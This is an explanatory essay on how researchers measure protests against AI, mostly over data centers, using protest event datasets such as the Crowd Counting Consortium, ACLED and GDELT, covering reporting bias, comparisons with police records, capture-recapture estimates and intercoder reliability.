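# Measuring and forecasting public mobilization against AI with protest event data

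## How protests become data

Sociologists and political scientists use protest event analysis to count protests and compare them across places and years. They collect reports of protests, mostly from the news, and build a dataset in which each row is one protest event. A protest event is a public gathering or action, at a stated place and date, in which people make a demand or voice a grievance. The columns list the date, the place, the people and groups involved, their demand, their tactics and, if reported, the crowd size.

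Protests against artificial intelligence (AI) multiplied in 2026, most of them over data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. Governments began publishing statistics on strikes in the late nineteenth century but did not do the same for marches and rallies, so American social scientists started compiling catalogs of protest events in the 1960s. Any figure for protests against AI comes from a catalog of this kind, and it depends on which sources the compilers read and what they agreed to call a protest.

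### From the street to the dataset

Suppose forty people stand outside a county office on a Tuesday evening with signs against a proposed data center. The rally lasts an hour, and some of them then go inside to speak at a public hearing.

A rally appears in a dataset only if somebody reports it. A local television station might run a story, the organizers might post photographs, or nobody outside the county might hear of it.

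Researchers then have to find the report among that week's other news. Only one to five percent of articles in large news databases concern protest, according to *Constructing Relational and Verifiable Protest Event Data* (Oliver, Hanna and Lim, 2023). At the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), an American project that logs protests almost as they happen, a program crawls news sites while staff review activists' social media accounts. Under the project's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, staff also search Google News, usually every day, for "protest" and "rally", and for "vigil", "march" and "demonstration" when they have time. That search could miss a story about residents who "packed the sidewalk", though the crawler might still catch it.

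A coder, often a graduate student, reads the report and decides whether the event qualifies. This is hard because reporters don't list events one by one. Oliver once needed a map of New York to work out that an article about police chasing protesters toward the Holland Tunnel had switched, without any transition, from a protest in Brooklyn to a different one at the tunnel. In the dataset on Black protest that Oliver and colleagues built from 1994–2010 newswire stories, 58 percent of the articles mentioned more than one protest.

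If the data center rally qualifies, the CCC coder fills in the date, the town, any groups that the sources name, and the other columns. The claims column matters most for a study of AI. The coder writes a short summary that begins with "for" or "against", then copies out slogans from signs and chants. A program later scans this text for keywords and attaches issue tags. If the coder writes "against data center" and leaves out AI, a later search for AI will miss the rally, though the coder probably wasn't thinking about such searches.

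The last step is merging duplicates. The television story, a newspaper article and the organizers' photographs may all describe the same forty people. CCC's coders check the existing rows for the same town and date, combine the reports into one row, and put semicolons between conflicting details. Errors at this step can add protests that never happened. The Dynamics of Collective Action dataset, which American scholars have used for decades, has a row for a march of 100 people in New York in October 1995. Oliver and colleagues traced it to an article about men who boarded buses in New York for the Million Man March in Washington, and about the volunteer work that several groups did afterwards. One of the groups was called One Hundred Black Men. Software can make errors on a larger scale. The journalist Mona Chalabi had to retract a 2014 analysis of rising kidnappings in Nigeria because GDELT,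 a machine-coded dataset, had counted a single kidnapping by Boko Haram hundreds of times a day.

Even with a perfect merge, researchers still have to decide what counts as one event. Only 53 percent of the 1,346 events that Oliver and colleagues identified were standalone gatherings on one day in one place. Many of the others were part of something larger, such as a rally with a splinter sit-in or a day of action, when one organizer or coalition coordinates protests in many places on the same date. Reporters tend to write that a day of action drew protesters in, say, twenty-five cities and then name only four. Oliver and colleagues make one row for each named city and one for all the unnamed cities, then link the rows so that users can decide later how to count them.

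### Four datasets and their rules

Research assistants for the Dynamics of Collective Action project read every page of 36 years of the daily *New York Times* and found 23,624 distinct events, according to *The Dynamics of Collective Action Corpus* (2023). Earlier researchers had worked from newspaper indexes. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, explain that an index gives neither all the protests a paper reported nor a representative sample of them. Reading every page solved that problem but took dozens of graduate students a decade. Olzak, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Action, United States, 1960-1995*, have now placed the data in a public archive.

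For years afterwards the United States had little comparable data, and cross-national protest datasets mostly left the country out (Dorff, Adcox and Konet, *Data innovations on protests in the United States*, 2023). Two projects have since filled the gap. The Crowd Counting Consortium grew out of an effort by the political scientists Jeremy Pressman and Erica Chenoweth to estimate turnout at the Women's March of January 21, 2017. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which monitors political violence and demonstrations worldwide, ran a three-month American pilot in 2019, and its regular coverage begins in 2020 (ACLED, *United States*, 2023).

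GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, uses software instead of human coders to scan news from around the world, identify who did what to whom, and give each action a code from a standard list called CAMEO. The list's protest category, described in Parus Analytics' *14: Protest*, includes strikes, blockades and riots. Such automated systems usually record a date, a location, some names and a verb. These details are not enough to tell whether a crowd was protesting against AI, so a researcher has to go back to the articles.

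| Dataset | Sources | Coverage | What one row stands for | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics of Collective Action | Every page of the daily *New York Times* | United States, 1960–1995 | One distinct event, even where an article describes several | Collective action to voice a grievance against a target, or support for one |
| ACLED | For the United States, over 2,800 sources: news media, trusted social media accounts, institutions, partner groups | Worldwide; United States from 2020 | One set of actors in one location on one day | Three or more people who gather in person for a shared cause |
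| CCC | News crawl, social media, searches, organizers' websites, public submissions | United States, from 2017 | One gathering in one town on one day | A public, free event that nobody organized to hurt people; one participant is enough |
| GDELT | News from around the world, read by software | Worldwide, from 1979 | One action that the software extracts from news text | Wording that matches a CAMEO protest code |

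Under these rules, the rally held by the forty people at the county office counts in both ACLED and CCC, but their speeches at the hearing do not. CCC excludes comments made at meetings of councils, school boards and other public bodies, unless the speakers deliberately and successfully disrupt the meeting. ACLED excludes town halls as regular political activity. CCC also explicitly excludes petitions, and neither dataset counts a lawsuit, because it is not a gathering. Leaving out hearings is a serious omission for data centers, since developers usually need permits or zoning changes from local boards, and a hearing is the obvious place to object. Opponents could attend hearings in large numbers for months without appearing in either dataset.

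Other researchers define protest events differently. The *Codebook for Content Analysis of Stories about Protest Events*, from the University of Wisconsin, includes public hearings and meetings. Oliver and colleagues include petitions, as well as lawsuits when an article describes one, and about 6 percent of their events consisted only of words, with no gathering. A comparison between two datasets can therefore be misleading even if both were coded correctly.

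The datasets would also differ in how they count labor disputes over AI. CCC stopped collecting strikes in April 2023 because a Cornell University project already tracked them, though it still records rallies in support of strikers. ACLED records a strike as a protest only if a demonstration accompanies it. GDELT classifies a strike as a protest whether or not anyone gathers.

Datasets also differ in how many people a protest must have to be counted. The *MM codebook*, for a cross-national dataset called Mass Mobilization, requires at least fifty. A lone hunger striker who sits outside an AI company's office for thirty days would produce thirty rows under CCC's rules for 2021 to 2024, one per day, and none under ACLED's.

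ACLED's counts are also lower in busy places, because its coders merge demonstrations that share a date, a cause and a city when they cannot clearly tell them apart. In ACLED's example, one newspaper might report five demonstrations within a few blocks in Atlanta as "five demonstrations" and another as "demonstrations". Counting by city and day keeps the total from depending on the reporter's wording. When two opposed crowds face each other, ACLED records one event and CCC records two.

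How a dataset treats announced events probably matters most for a day of action. ACLED codes a protest only after a source has reported that it took place. CCC's 2021 to 2024 guidelines had coders enter planned events in advance and delete them only if they learned of a cancellation. CCC reasoned that a listed event with no news coverage had more likely gone ahead unnoticed than failed to happen. That assumption is plausible for an experienced local group but less safe for a new national coalition that posts a hundred sites on a map. For such a coalition, the number of rows partly reflects how many events the organizers hoped to hold.

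Sources also change, and adding new ones can increase the number of recorded events even when the number of protests hasn't risen. When ACLED's researchers adopt a productive new source, they first add its older events to the dataset to limit artificial spikes. CCC began using Telegram in late 2021 and Mastodon in November 2022. Anyone looking for a surge, meaning a rise in protest well above the level predicted from recent history, has to account for such changes first.

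GDELT raises a different difficulty because its charts often measure media attention. *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles* plots the percentage of GDELT's monitored news coverage that mentions at least one protest, treating coverage as a proxy for importance. One famous march can raise that percentage more than fifty small rallies. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues extracted protests in six European countries from GDELT and found that they had to collect additional data before the results could withstand scientific scrutiny.

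### Terms for errors and warnings

Selection bias arises because some protests are more likely than others to be reported. Reporting probability is the chance that a protest of a given kind appears in the sources. If a news station covers a rally where police arrest someone but ignores a quiet one in the next county, the dataset will make protest look more confrontational than it is. Description bias concerns the protests that are reported. For example, a reporter might write "dozens" when two hundred people came, or mention the protesters' worry about electricity bills but omit their objection to AI. Earl and colleagues judged description bias the milder problem, at least for the basic facts of an event, which newspapers tend to get right.

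Precision is the share of items flagged by a search or a coder that are correct. The Crowd Counting Consortium's dashboard for protests since January 2025, *US Protest Events*, has a search box for claims that matches the start of words, so typing AI without quotation marks should also bring up protests about foreign aid and air quality. Recall is the share of true items that are flagged. Quotation marks would exclude the foreign aid protests, but the search would still miss every rally whose claim is recorded only as "against data center". Human coders miss events too. Oliver and colleagues report that tested coders at SPEED, an event-data project that trains its coders for 70 hours, found 72 to 85 percent of the relevant events.

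A base rate is how often an outcome occurs overall, and when it is low, even an accurate filter can have low precision. Suppose 300 of 10,000 news articles, or 3 percent, describe a protest. A filter that catches 90 percent of those flags 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,700 articles, that adds 485 false hits, so precision is 270 out of 755, or about 36 percent. The filter classifies roughly 95 percent of all articles correctly, but nearly two thirds of the articles it passes to coders don't describe a protest. Forecasters have the same problem, since in most places and most weeks no protest against AI takes place.

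Lead time is how far ahead of an event a signal or forecast is available. If an organizer announces on June 1 that a rally will be held on June 15, the announcement gives two weeks of lead time. Records of past protests give no lead time on the protests they describe. ACLED publishes data each Tuesday for the week that ended the previous Friday, so a demonstration is at least four days old when it appears. Such data can give warning of the next protest only if earlier protests help to predict it.

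### Opinion, organization and protest

News coverage of a "backlash" against AI often doesn't distinguish between people's opinions, the groups they have formed and their public actions. Polls measure opinion but are a poor guide to turnout, because even enormous protests involve a small part of the population. *Faces in the crowd*, a study of how to survey protesters, cites a poll taken after the Egyptian revolution of 2011 in which only 8 percent of respondents, 97 people, said they had taken part. General surveys that ask about protest rarely establish which protest a person joined, or when.

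Protest event data contain only limited information about a movement's organization, meaning its groups, members, money and staff. CCC's coders list any organization that a source connects with an event. If the sources name none, the coders leave the column blank, which may mean that no group was involved or that the reporter did not ask. Earl and colleagues warn that scholars interested in the internal workings of a movement will get little from such data. For example, a group could double its membership and spend the year on a lawsuit without holding any protests that would appear in the data.

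Protest can also rise suddenly when opinion does not change. When a company files plans for a new data center, people who have disliked the idea for years have a specific site to oppose and a scheduled board vote to try to influence.

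## Which protests the news misses

To find out which protests the news misses, researchers need a list of protests from another source. The most useful lists come from police departments. Many American cities require organizers to get a permit to march in the street or rally on government property, and police also log some gatherings held without one. Researchers search newspapers for any mention of each event on the police list. The share of events they find is an estimate of the probability that the news reports a protest.

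### Checks against police records

McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of protest*, compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and three national television networks. The media covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001), in *From Protest to Agenda-Building*, put the share at roughly 2 percent, but they mentioned it only in passing and gave no calculation. The Washington records also include leafleting and literature tables, which reporters almost never write about.

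The two strongest predictors of coverage were crowd size and whether the protest concerned something already in the news. Media scholars speak of issue attention cycles, in which reporters and editors take up a topic for a while and then drop it. According to *News as Data, News as Action* (Oliver 2014), the press favored protests about the war in Lebanon, nuclear weapons and the Equal Rights Amendment in 1982, and protests about the Gulf War, health care and jobs in 1991. Environmental protests got less coverage than average in 1991. The share of protests that reached the news fell steeply between the two years, even among the largest demonstrations.

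Washington is unusual because so many of its demonstrators compete for national attention. In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, Oliver and Myers (1999) studied Madison, Wisconsin, a state capital of about 200,000 people that then had two daily newspapers. They combined permits and logs from three police agencies with a city committee's records of street closures. Myers also read all 130,000 entries in the city police log for 1994 and found a dozen protests. The records held 382 public events, including concerts and block parties, and the newspapers mentioned 32 percent of them within about two weeks of the date. They also mentioned 44 percent of the 49 rallies, marches, vigils and unpermitted protests in that time.

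Protests were more likely than the average event to get into the papers, largely because conflict attracts coverage. The papers mentioned 52 percent of the events that involved a social or political conflict and 28 percent of the others. Coverage also depended on who sponsored the event. The papers mentioned nine of the ten events sponsored by business associations but only two of the six sponsored by local movement groups.

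In *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, Oliver and Maney (2000) extended the Madison study to cover 1993 through 1996 and searched a full year of newspapers around each event. The papers mentioned 46 percent of 242 protests.

| Madison protests, 1993–1996 | Number in police records | Share in either newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 people | 61 | 20% |
| 16–30 people | 56 | 39% |
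| 31–99 people | 80 | 58% |
| 100–499 people | 36 | 64% |
| 500 people or more | 9 | 100% |
| About a legislative issue | 49 | 73% |
| About another conflict | 153 | 42% |
| No conflict | 40 | 30% |
| March from the capitol or campus to elsewhere | 35 | 66% |
| At the capitol | 129 | 53% |
| Outdoors, away from the capitol and campus | 20 | 30% |

The size figures are rough because two thirds of the police records didn't indicate crowd size and the researchers had to estimate it, but the pattern is strong. Newspapers covered nearly all of the biggest protests, so Oliver found that the protests they reported included a large share of the people who protested in Madison, even though they missed more than half of the protests. A study that relies on news reports therefore misses less if it adds up participants than if it counts events.

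Many of these features go together. Protests about legislation, for example, tend to happen at the capitol. When Oliver and Maney held the other features constant, size still mattered, as did a pending legislative fight, the number of police, amplified sound and being held on a Monday, when the legislature does not meet and news is slow. Protests with an organizer from outside the area were much less likely to get coverage. Other kinds of conflict no longer made a significant difference, so conflict seems to have helped mainly when it was linked to what the legislature was doing. Reporters were already assigned to the capitol and could easily walk outside.

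### Checks that avoid the police

Police records also miss protests. City police in Madison told Oliver and Myers that they kept no record of law-abiding events, even ones they had watched for hours. People could gather on a city sidewalk without a permit as long as they left room for others to pass. Forty people holding signs outside a county office might therefore leave no trace in police files.

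Oliver reports a test of this for May 1994, in which the Madison team searched the newspapers for every public event, whether or not the police knew of it. Of all the events on either list, 63 percent appeared only in the newspapers, 15 percent only in police records and 22 percent in both. Many of the events the police missed took place indoors on private property, where officers had no reason to be. These were public events of every kind, so the split for protests alone may differ. The 46 percent figure describes only protests that the police noticed, and the quietest protests are probably missing from both police records and newspapers.

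A survey can find protests without relying on newspapers or police. *A New Picture of Protest* (2018) describes the National Study of Protest Events (NSPE), which Beyerlein and colleagues built from a hypernetwork sample. In such a sample, researchers ask randomly chosen people which protests they attended and treat those protests as a sample of events. A march of 10,000 people is a hundred times more likely to be named than a rally of 100, but analysts can correct for this by giving small events more weight.

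For comparison, the NSPE team found 978 protests from the same period in four large newspapers, one in each main census region. The types of protest captured by the survey and the newspapers differed in many ways, but participants and journalists gave largely similar descriptions of the same event. This fits Earl and colleagues' judgment that description bias is the milder problem.

A hypernetwork sample, which identifies protests by asking a sample of people which ones they attended, would work poorly for tracking protest against AI from month to month. If one adult in 500 had attended such a protest in the past year, a survey of 2,000 adults would include about four attendees. A very large survey could serve as an occasional check on news-based counts.

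Researchers who study armed conflict have been able to check news-based data against military records. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 study in which Nils Weidmann compared news-based data on violence in Afghanistan with the military's own incident reports. The news data usually had the right district but often not the right village, especially in remote areas, and the casualty counts were fairly accurate. In 2016 Weidmann questioned a finding that mobile phone coverage in Africa had increased violence. Phones also make it easier for witnesses to reach a journalist, so recorded attacks might increase when an area gained a signal, even if the fighting had not changed.

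Florian Hollenbach and Jan Pierskalla, who reported the original finding, replied with two tests. First, they kept only the attacks with many deaths, which the news should pick up with or without phones. Then they added invented attacks to areas without phone coverage, to simulate the news having missed up to a quarter of the events there. The relationship remained in both tests. Rallies and deadly attacks get different amounts of attention, so the Afghan and African results are little help in estimating how many protests go unreported, but the two tests would work just as well on protest data.

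### When the reporting probability changes

The number of protests in a dataset is roughly the number that happened multiplied by the reporting probability. Suppose the probability is 0.2 every year and the number of protests grows from 100 to 250. The dataset will contain about 20 protests at first and about 50 later. Both counts are far too low, but the growth is right because the recorded and actual numbers both increase by a factor of 2.5.

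Now suppose that 100 protests take place each year and the reporting probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The dataset again shows 20 protests and then 50. Researchers cannot tell from these counts whether protests increased or reporting improved, however carefully they code the articles. Reporting bias always distorts the level, but it distorts the trend only when the bias changes over time.

The bias can also change even if each kind of protest keeps the same chance of coverage. Suppose reporters cover 20 percent of small protests and 80 percent of large ones. In a year with 90 small protests and 10 large ones, the dataset records 26. If the next year has 70 small and 30 large, it records 38. The recorded count rises by nearly half because more of the protests were large, even though the total number stayed at 100.

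Madison shows how far the probability can move in practice. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

| Year | Protests in police records | Share in the newspapers | Protests a newspaper reader would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 48 | 42% | 20 |
| 1994 | 49 | 47% | 23 |
| 1995 | 68 | 62% | 42 |
| 1996 | 77 | 35% | 27 |

Between 1995 and 1996, the number of protests rose by 13 percent, while the number reported in newspapers fell by 36 percent. Someone relying only on newspapers would have concluded that protest peaked in 1995 and then collapsed. Oliver and Maney traced part of the 1995 peak to fights over legislation, which the papers covered well. In 1996, protests about other issues increased, but the papers covered them less. The researchers suspected that the presidential election took up the space, but Oliver presents this as speculation, and the data include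 only one election year, which is too few to establish it.

In the most extreme cases, news coverage drops when there is most to report. Oliver cites Patrick Ball's work on state killings in Guatemala, where the government intimidated the press at the height of the terror.

Reviewers disagree about how far to trust newspaper data. Earl and colleagues considered the data largely sound if researchers use them cautiously. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues replied in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (2005) that the data often fall short of an acceptable standard, because the biases vary by newspaper, year and place, which makes them hard to correct. For questions about growth over a few years, the Madison figures support Ortiz and colleagues, because the newspapers had the direction of change wrong and researchers in 1996 could not have discovered this just by being cautious.

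Better reporting can explain only so much of a rise in recorded protests, because the probability that a protest is reported cannot exceed 1. If that probability starts at 0.46, as in Madison, better reporting can multiply the count by at most about 2.2. If it starts at 0.2, the maximum is five, so a tenfold rise in recorded protests would mean that the true number had at least doubled. This limit is much less useful if the probability starts near the 2 percent that Smith and colleagues mention for Washington, because better reporting alone could then produce a fiftyfold rise.

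### Data centers and the loss of local newspapers

Data centers became a national story in 2025 and 2026, and the Washington study gives good reason to expect that this made the news more likely to report protests against them. A local editor who ignored thirty people outside a zoning office in 2023 could cover the same protest in 2026 as part of the national story. Some of the recorded growth in protest against data centers is therefore likely to be growth in coverage. How much depends on what share of these protests the news covered before 2025. Television reports may exaggerate the growth more than newspaper reports do, because McCarthy and colleagues found signs that television was becoming more dependent on attention cycles by 1991.

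Protests against data centers have probably had fairly good news coverage. A dispute over a data center usually leads to a vote by a local board, and in Madison, Wisconsin, protests tied to a legislative decision had the highest coverage of any topic group. Newspapers there also covered five of eight protests about mining, during a long fight over a proposed mine at Crandon, in the same state. A picket that demands a halt to AI development, with no vote pending, is more like the 153 Madison protests about other conflicts, of which the papers covered 42 percent. If the same difference holds for AI protests, a dataset built from news reports will overstate the share that are about data centers.

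It is less clear whether the papers would have covered the rally of forty people on a Tuesday evening. In Madison they covered 58 percent of protests of about that size and 64 percent of Tuesday protests, but only 35 percent of evening protests, and many local boards meet in the evening. These groups overlap, so multiplying the percentages would not give the rally's chance of coverage. The papers covered 60 percent of protests at speeches or hearings, compared with 40 percent of protests held on their own, but the first group had only 15 protests.

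Heavy news interest can also lower a protest's chance of being covered, because newspapers and broadcasts have limited room, which media scholars call the news hole. During the busiest months in the Madison data, when dozens of marches, ceremonies and displays competed for space, the share of protests covered dropped from about half to roughly 40 percent. If fifty towns protest against data centers in the same week, a regional paper may run one article about all of them that names only three.

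News stories cause protests, as Oliver points out, because people learn from them that there is something to object to. Someone who reads that a company wants to build a data center next to a school might organize a rally the following week. Correcting the trend by dividing the number of recorded protests by the number of news stories about data centers would therefore remove real growth along with the apparent growth that comes only from more coverage.

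Local newspapers matter because distance strongly affects coverage. Ortiz and colleagues cite a finding that the *New York Times* was thirty times more likely to report a riot or similar disorder if it happened in New York City. They also cite work from 1975 in which the number of disorders recorded for a city depended heavily on whether a wire service had an office there. Another argument they cite is that newspapers with smaller staffs cover less movement activity. Many American newspapers have closed or cut staff since the Madison study. Oliver and Maney's 46 percent came from a capital city with two competing dailies, so the figure is probably much lower for a rural county with none.

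Suppose a county has ten protests a year against a data center, and its newspaper closes. If the probability that a protest is reported drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the dataset will show five protests one year and one the next, and opposition will seem to have faded. Meanwhile, a suburban county with a television station nearby loses no records. Developers often look for cheap land outside the cities, so some of the most determined opposition may be in places the data barely cover. The Crowd Counting Consortium and ACLED both read social media, which should recover some of the missing protests, but only if someone in the county posts photographs publicly and a coder finds them.

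### Adding sources and holding them fixed

Reading more newspapers may add few protests, because outlets that work in similar ways tend to miss the same ones. Madison's two dailies, the liberal *Capital Times* and the moderate *Wisconsin State Journal*, had separate staffs and opposing politics, yet 70 percent of the 220 events that either paper covered appeared in both. Adding the *State Journal* to the *Capital Times* brought in only another 13 percent.

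National newspapers are a worse starting point. Myers and Caniglia (2004) compiled reports of civil disorders in 1968 and 1969 from newspapers across the United States, and found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together had covered fewer than half of them. Since the full list also came from newspapers, the true share was presumably lower. In some comparisons, adding the *Post* to the *Times* made the data less like the full list. An extra source adds events, but if it favors the same cities and the same dramatic incidents, it does not make the sample more representative.

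Oliver recommends using several local newspapers and checking them against police records and the files of movement organizations. This is sensible advice for studying data center protests, where the best additional sources are probably those that do not depend on a reporter's interest, such as permit files or the minutes of public hearings. Maney and Oliver found in *Finding Collective Events* that different search strategies gave very different results even within the same newspapers, because stories about an event may appear well before or after it.

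Researchers can avoid the artificial growth that comes from adding sources by counting only the protests reported by a fixed panel of outlets that published throughout the period. If the full dataset shows five times as many protests in 2026 as in 2023 and the fixed panel shows three times as many, much of the gap between the two figures probably comes from the new sources.

The Madison study shows that using a fixed panel of newspapers does not keep the probability that a protest is reported constant. The researchers used the same two newspapers and the same kind of search in all four years, and that probability still ranged from 35 to 62 percent. Editors' interests can still change, which is the main worry for a period when data centers became a national story.

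The panel may not stay fixed. Ortiz and colleagues found that the contents of news databases kept changing as copyright disputes and storage limits led to material being added and removed. Newspapers also drop out when they close, and a panel of only the surviving papers will underrepresent the places that lost theirs. Most events have no second report to make up for the loss. In the dataset on Black protest from Oliver and colleagues, 69 percent of the events appeared in only one article.

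Software can help to choose a panel of news outlets with more even coverage. In *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2018) trained a model to predict which events each outlet would cover, much as a recommendation system suggests films based on the choices of similar viewers. They used five separate weeks of GDELT data from late 2016, each with more than 9,000 outlets. The predictable differences in coverage let them select outlets that complemented one another. However, they had first removed every event covered by fewer than five outlets, so the method does not help with rallies that only one local website reported.

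A simpler precaution is to follow only large protests, much as Hollenbach and Pierskalla followed only deadly attacks. The Madison papers covered all nine protests with 500 people or more, and where coverage is complete, a trend cannot come from better reporting. But nine protests in four years are very few, and most gatherings at county offices would be too small to include. Researchers would also need to know the size of each crowd, which sources often leave out. In Washington, coverage declined even for the largest demonstrations, so this precaution is less reliable with national outlets.

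### Estimating protests that nobody recorded

Unlike these remedies, capture-recapture estimates how many protests are missing. Biologists developed it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. In 2015, Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed applying it to event data, with two lists of events in place of the two catches.

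Suppose that one list of protests against data centers has 80 events, another has 60, and 40 events are on both. Two thirds of the events on the second list are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all the protests, then the first list must contain about two thirds of all the protests as well. Since it contains 80, there were about 120. The general formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

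where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. Here it gives 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The two lists together hold 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different events, so about 20 protests are on neither.

The result is correct only if being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. That is rarely true of protests, because large ones are usually more likely to be on both lists. Suppose there are 200 protests, 50 large and 150 small, and each list independently includes 80 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones. Each list will then have 40 large protests and 30 small ones, or 70 in all. The lists will share 32 large protests and 6 small ones, or 38 in all. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 38, or about 129 protests, instead of 200.

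The estimate is too low because large protests make up most of the overlap between the lists. This makes the lists look more complete than they are, although 98 protests, almost all of them small, are on neither. Applying the formula to each size group separately corrects the estimate. It gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 large protests and 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 small ones, which add up to the right total. This only works if the lists record crowd sizes. The protests would also have to be split by anything else that makes both lists more likely to include them, such as an arrest or a location near a newsroom.

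If the lists favor different events, the formula overestimates how many events both lists missed. In Madison in May 1994, 85 percent of all recorded events appeared in newspapers, 37 percent in police records and 22 percent in both. The formula would imply another 43 unrecorded events for every 100 recorded. But if newspapers were more likely to cover the indoor events that police rarely see, that alone would reduce the overlap and make the estimate of 43 too high.

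Lists can also overlap because they share sources. The Crowd Counting Consortium and ACLED both use local news, so one article can put a rally into both datasets. Comparing these two lists would therefore show a large overlap and give an estimated total that is too low. A list from organizers is better, although organizers who keep good records probably also send out press releases.

Matching mistakes also affect the estimate, because the formula divides by the number of events that appear on both lists. Oliver and colleagues describe articles about protests over the police killing of Amadou Diallo, some of which placed the protests at the site of the killing and others at his home. These were the same place, because Diallo was shot on his front steps. If a coder missed four of the 40 matches in the data center example, the estimate would rise from 120 to 133. A missed match has a larger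 effect when the lists are short. Lists of 20 and 15 events that share five give an estimate of 60, but missing one match raises it to 75.

The formula also gives an estimate of the first list's reporting probability, which may be its most useful result for studying protest against AI. In the example, this is the share of the second list that also appears on the first, 40 out of 60. Researchers could take permit files or hearing minutes from a sample of counties, repeat the comparison for each year from 2023 to 2026, and see whether the share of those protests that reached the news went up. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.6, they would know that the change in reporting alone had doubled the count. This would hold even if the estimate of the total number of protests was poor, as long as the counties kept their records in the same way throughout. Researchers would need to request the files soon, because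 Madison's police had already thrown out the 1993 parade permits when researchers began collecting data there.

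## How well human coders agree, and what counts as a protest against AI

To turn news reports into data, coders first decide whether a report describes a protest event, and if so how many. They then record the features of each event, such as the demand, the organizers and the crowd size.

Human coders can disagree about whether a news story reports a protest and about what the protest was against. One coder might miss a rally of forty people outside a county office because it is mentioned only in the last paragraph of a story about zoning. Two others might both record the rally, but one could list the grievance as AI and the other as electricity bills.

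Intercoder reliability is the extent to which people who independently code the same material get the same results. Researchers test it by giving several coders the same document and comparing their coding, as HRDAG's *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* explains for testimony about human rights abuses. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely.

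### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same label, for example when both judge whether each of 100 protest events was a protest against AI.

| | Coder B: AI protest | Coder B: not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: AI protest | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: not AI | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 events, so percent agreement is 80 percent. But they would have agreed on many of these by chance. Each coder says yes to 30 percent of the events. If they labeled events at random at that rate, both would say yes to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58 percent.

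Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that coders could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

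α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed share of disagreements, here 0.20. De is the share to expect if someone pooled both coders' labels and paired them at random. The pool has 60 yeses and 140 noes, so De is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or about 0.42, and alpha is about 0.53. Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing answers. For crowd sizes, it can count 200 versus 210 as a smaller disagreement than 200 versus 2,000.

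Percent agreement is especially misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders judge 1,000 protests of every kind. They agree that 10 were about AI and 970 were not, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder labeling a different 10 as AI protests. They agree 98 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.49, and when one coder labels a protest as about AI, the other agrees only half the time.

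Researchers usually require an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept values between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. Standards for kappa vary more. Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011), in *Events Data as Bismarck's Sausages?*, cite one recommendation of at least 0.80 or 0.90 and a more lenient scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The two invented coders' agreement would be moderate on the lenient scale but too low by the usual standard for alpha. A test on 100 events is also imprecise. By the usual approximation, a kappa of 0.52 from such a test is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.71.

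### What published tests have found

Real coders have done about as well as the invented ones. In *Protest Event Analysis*, Lorenzini, Kriesi and colleagues (2021) had 35 graduate students code news agency reports about 30 European countries from 2000 to 2015. They gave the students a list of actions that counted as protest, such as strikes, marches and petitions, because they thought a theoretical definition would be too hard to apply. Fourteen of the coders then read the same 65 documents.

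Two coders matched on an event if they recorded the same date, country and type of action. Pairs of coders had an average F1 score of 0.60, so if each coder listed ten events, roughly six would be on both lists. This test was lenient because it compared locations only by country, while the project's definition separates events by city.

For the events that both coders found, the average kappa was 0.57 for the actors, 0.53 for the issue and 0.45 for the number of participants. Lorenzini and colleagues note that researchers usually call values from 0.40 to 0.60 fair to good, but they were surprised that the scores weren't higher, given how few categories the coders had to choose from.

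The score for issues matters most for a study of AI. The coders had nine issue categories, and none was for technology. They would probably have put a protest against a data center under the environment, which included infrastructure projects, and a protest by actors against voice cloning under one of the two economic categories. They would have put a rally to halt AI development under "others". Counting the AI protests afterwards would have required going back to the articles.

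The SPEED project, which trains its coders for 70 hours, had better results. According to Oliver and colleagues, its tested coders recorded event details accurately 75 to 89 percent of the time. These are percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared directly with kappa.

The main American datasets provide less evidence of how well coders agree. ACLED (2023) describes three rounds of review each week, in which researchers check their own rows, a manager compares coders across a region, and a final reviewer compares regions. This probably catches many mistakes, but it doesn't yield an agreement figure, because a manager who can see the first coder's answer is not judging independently. ACLED gives no such figure, and neither does the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) in its guidelines. A second CCC coder may add to a row, but does so after seeing what the first one wrote.

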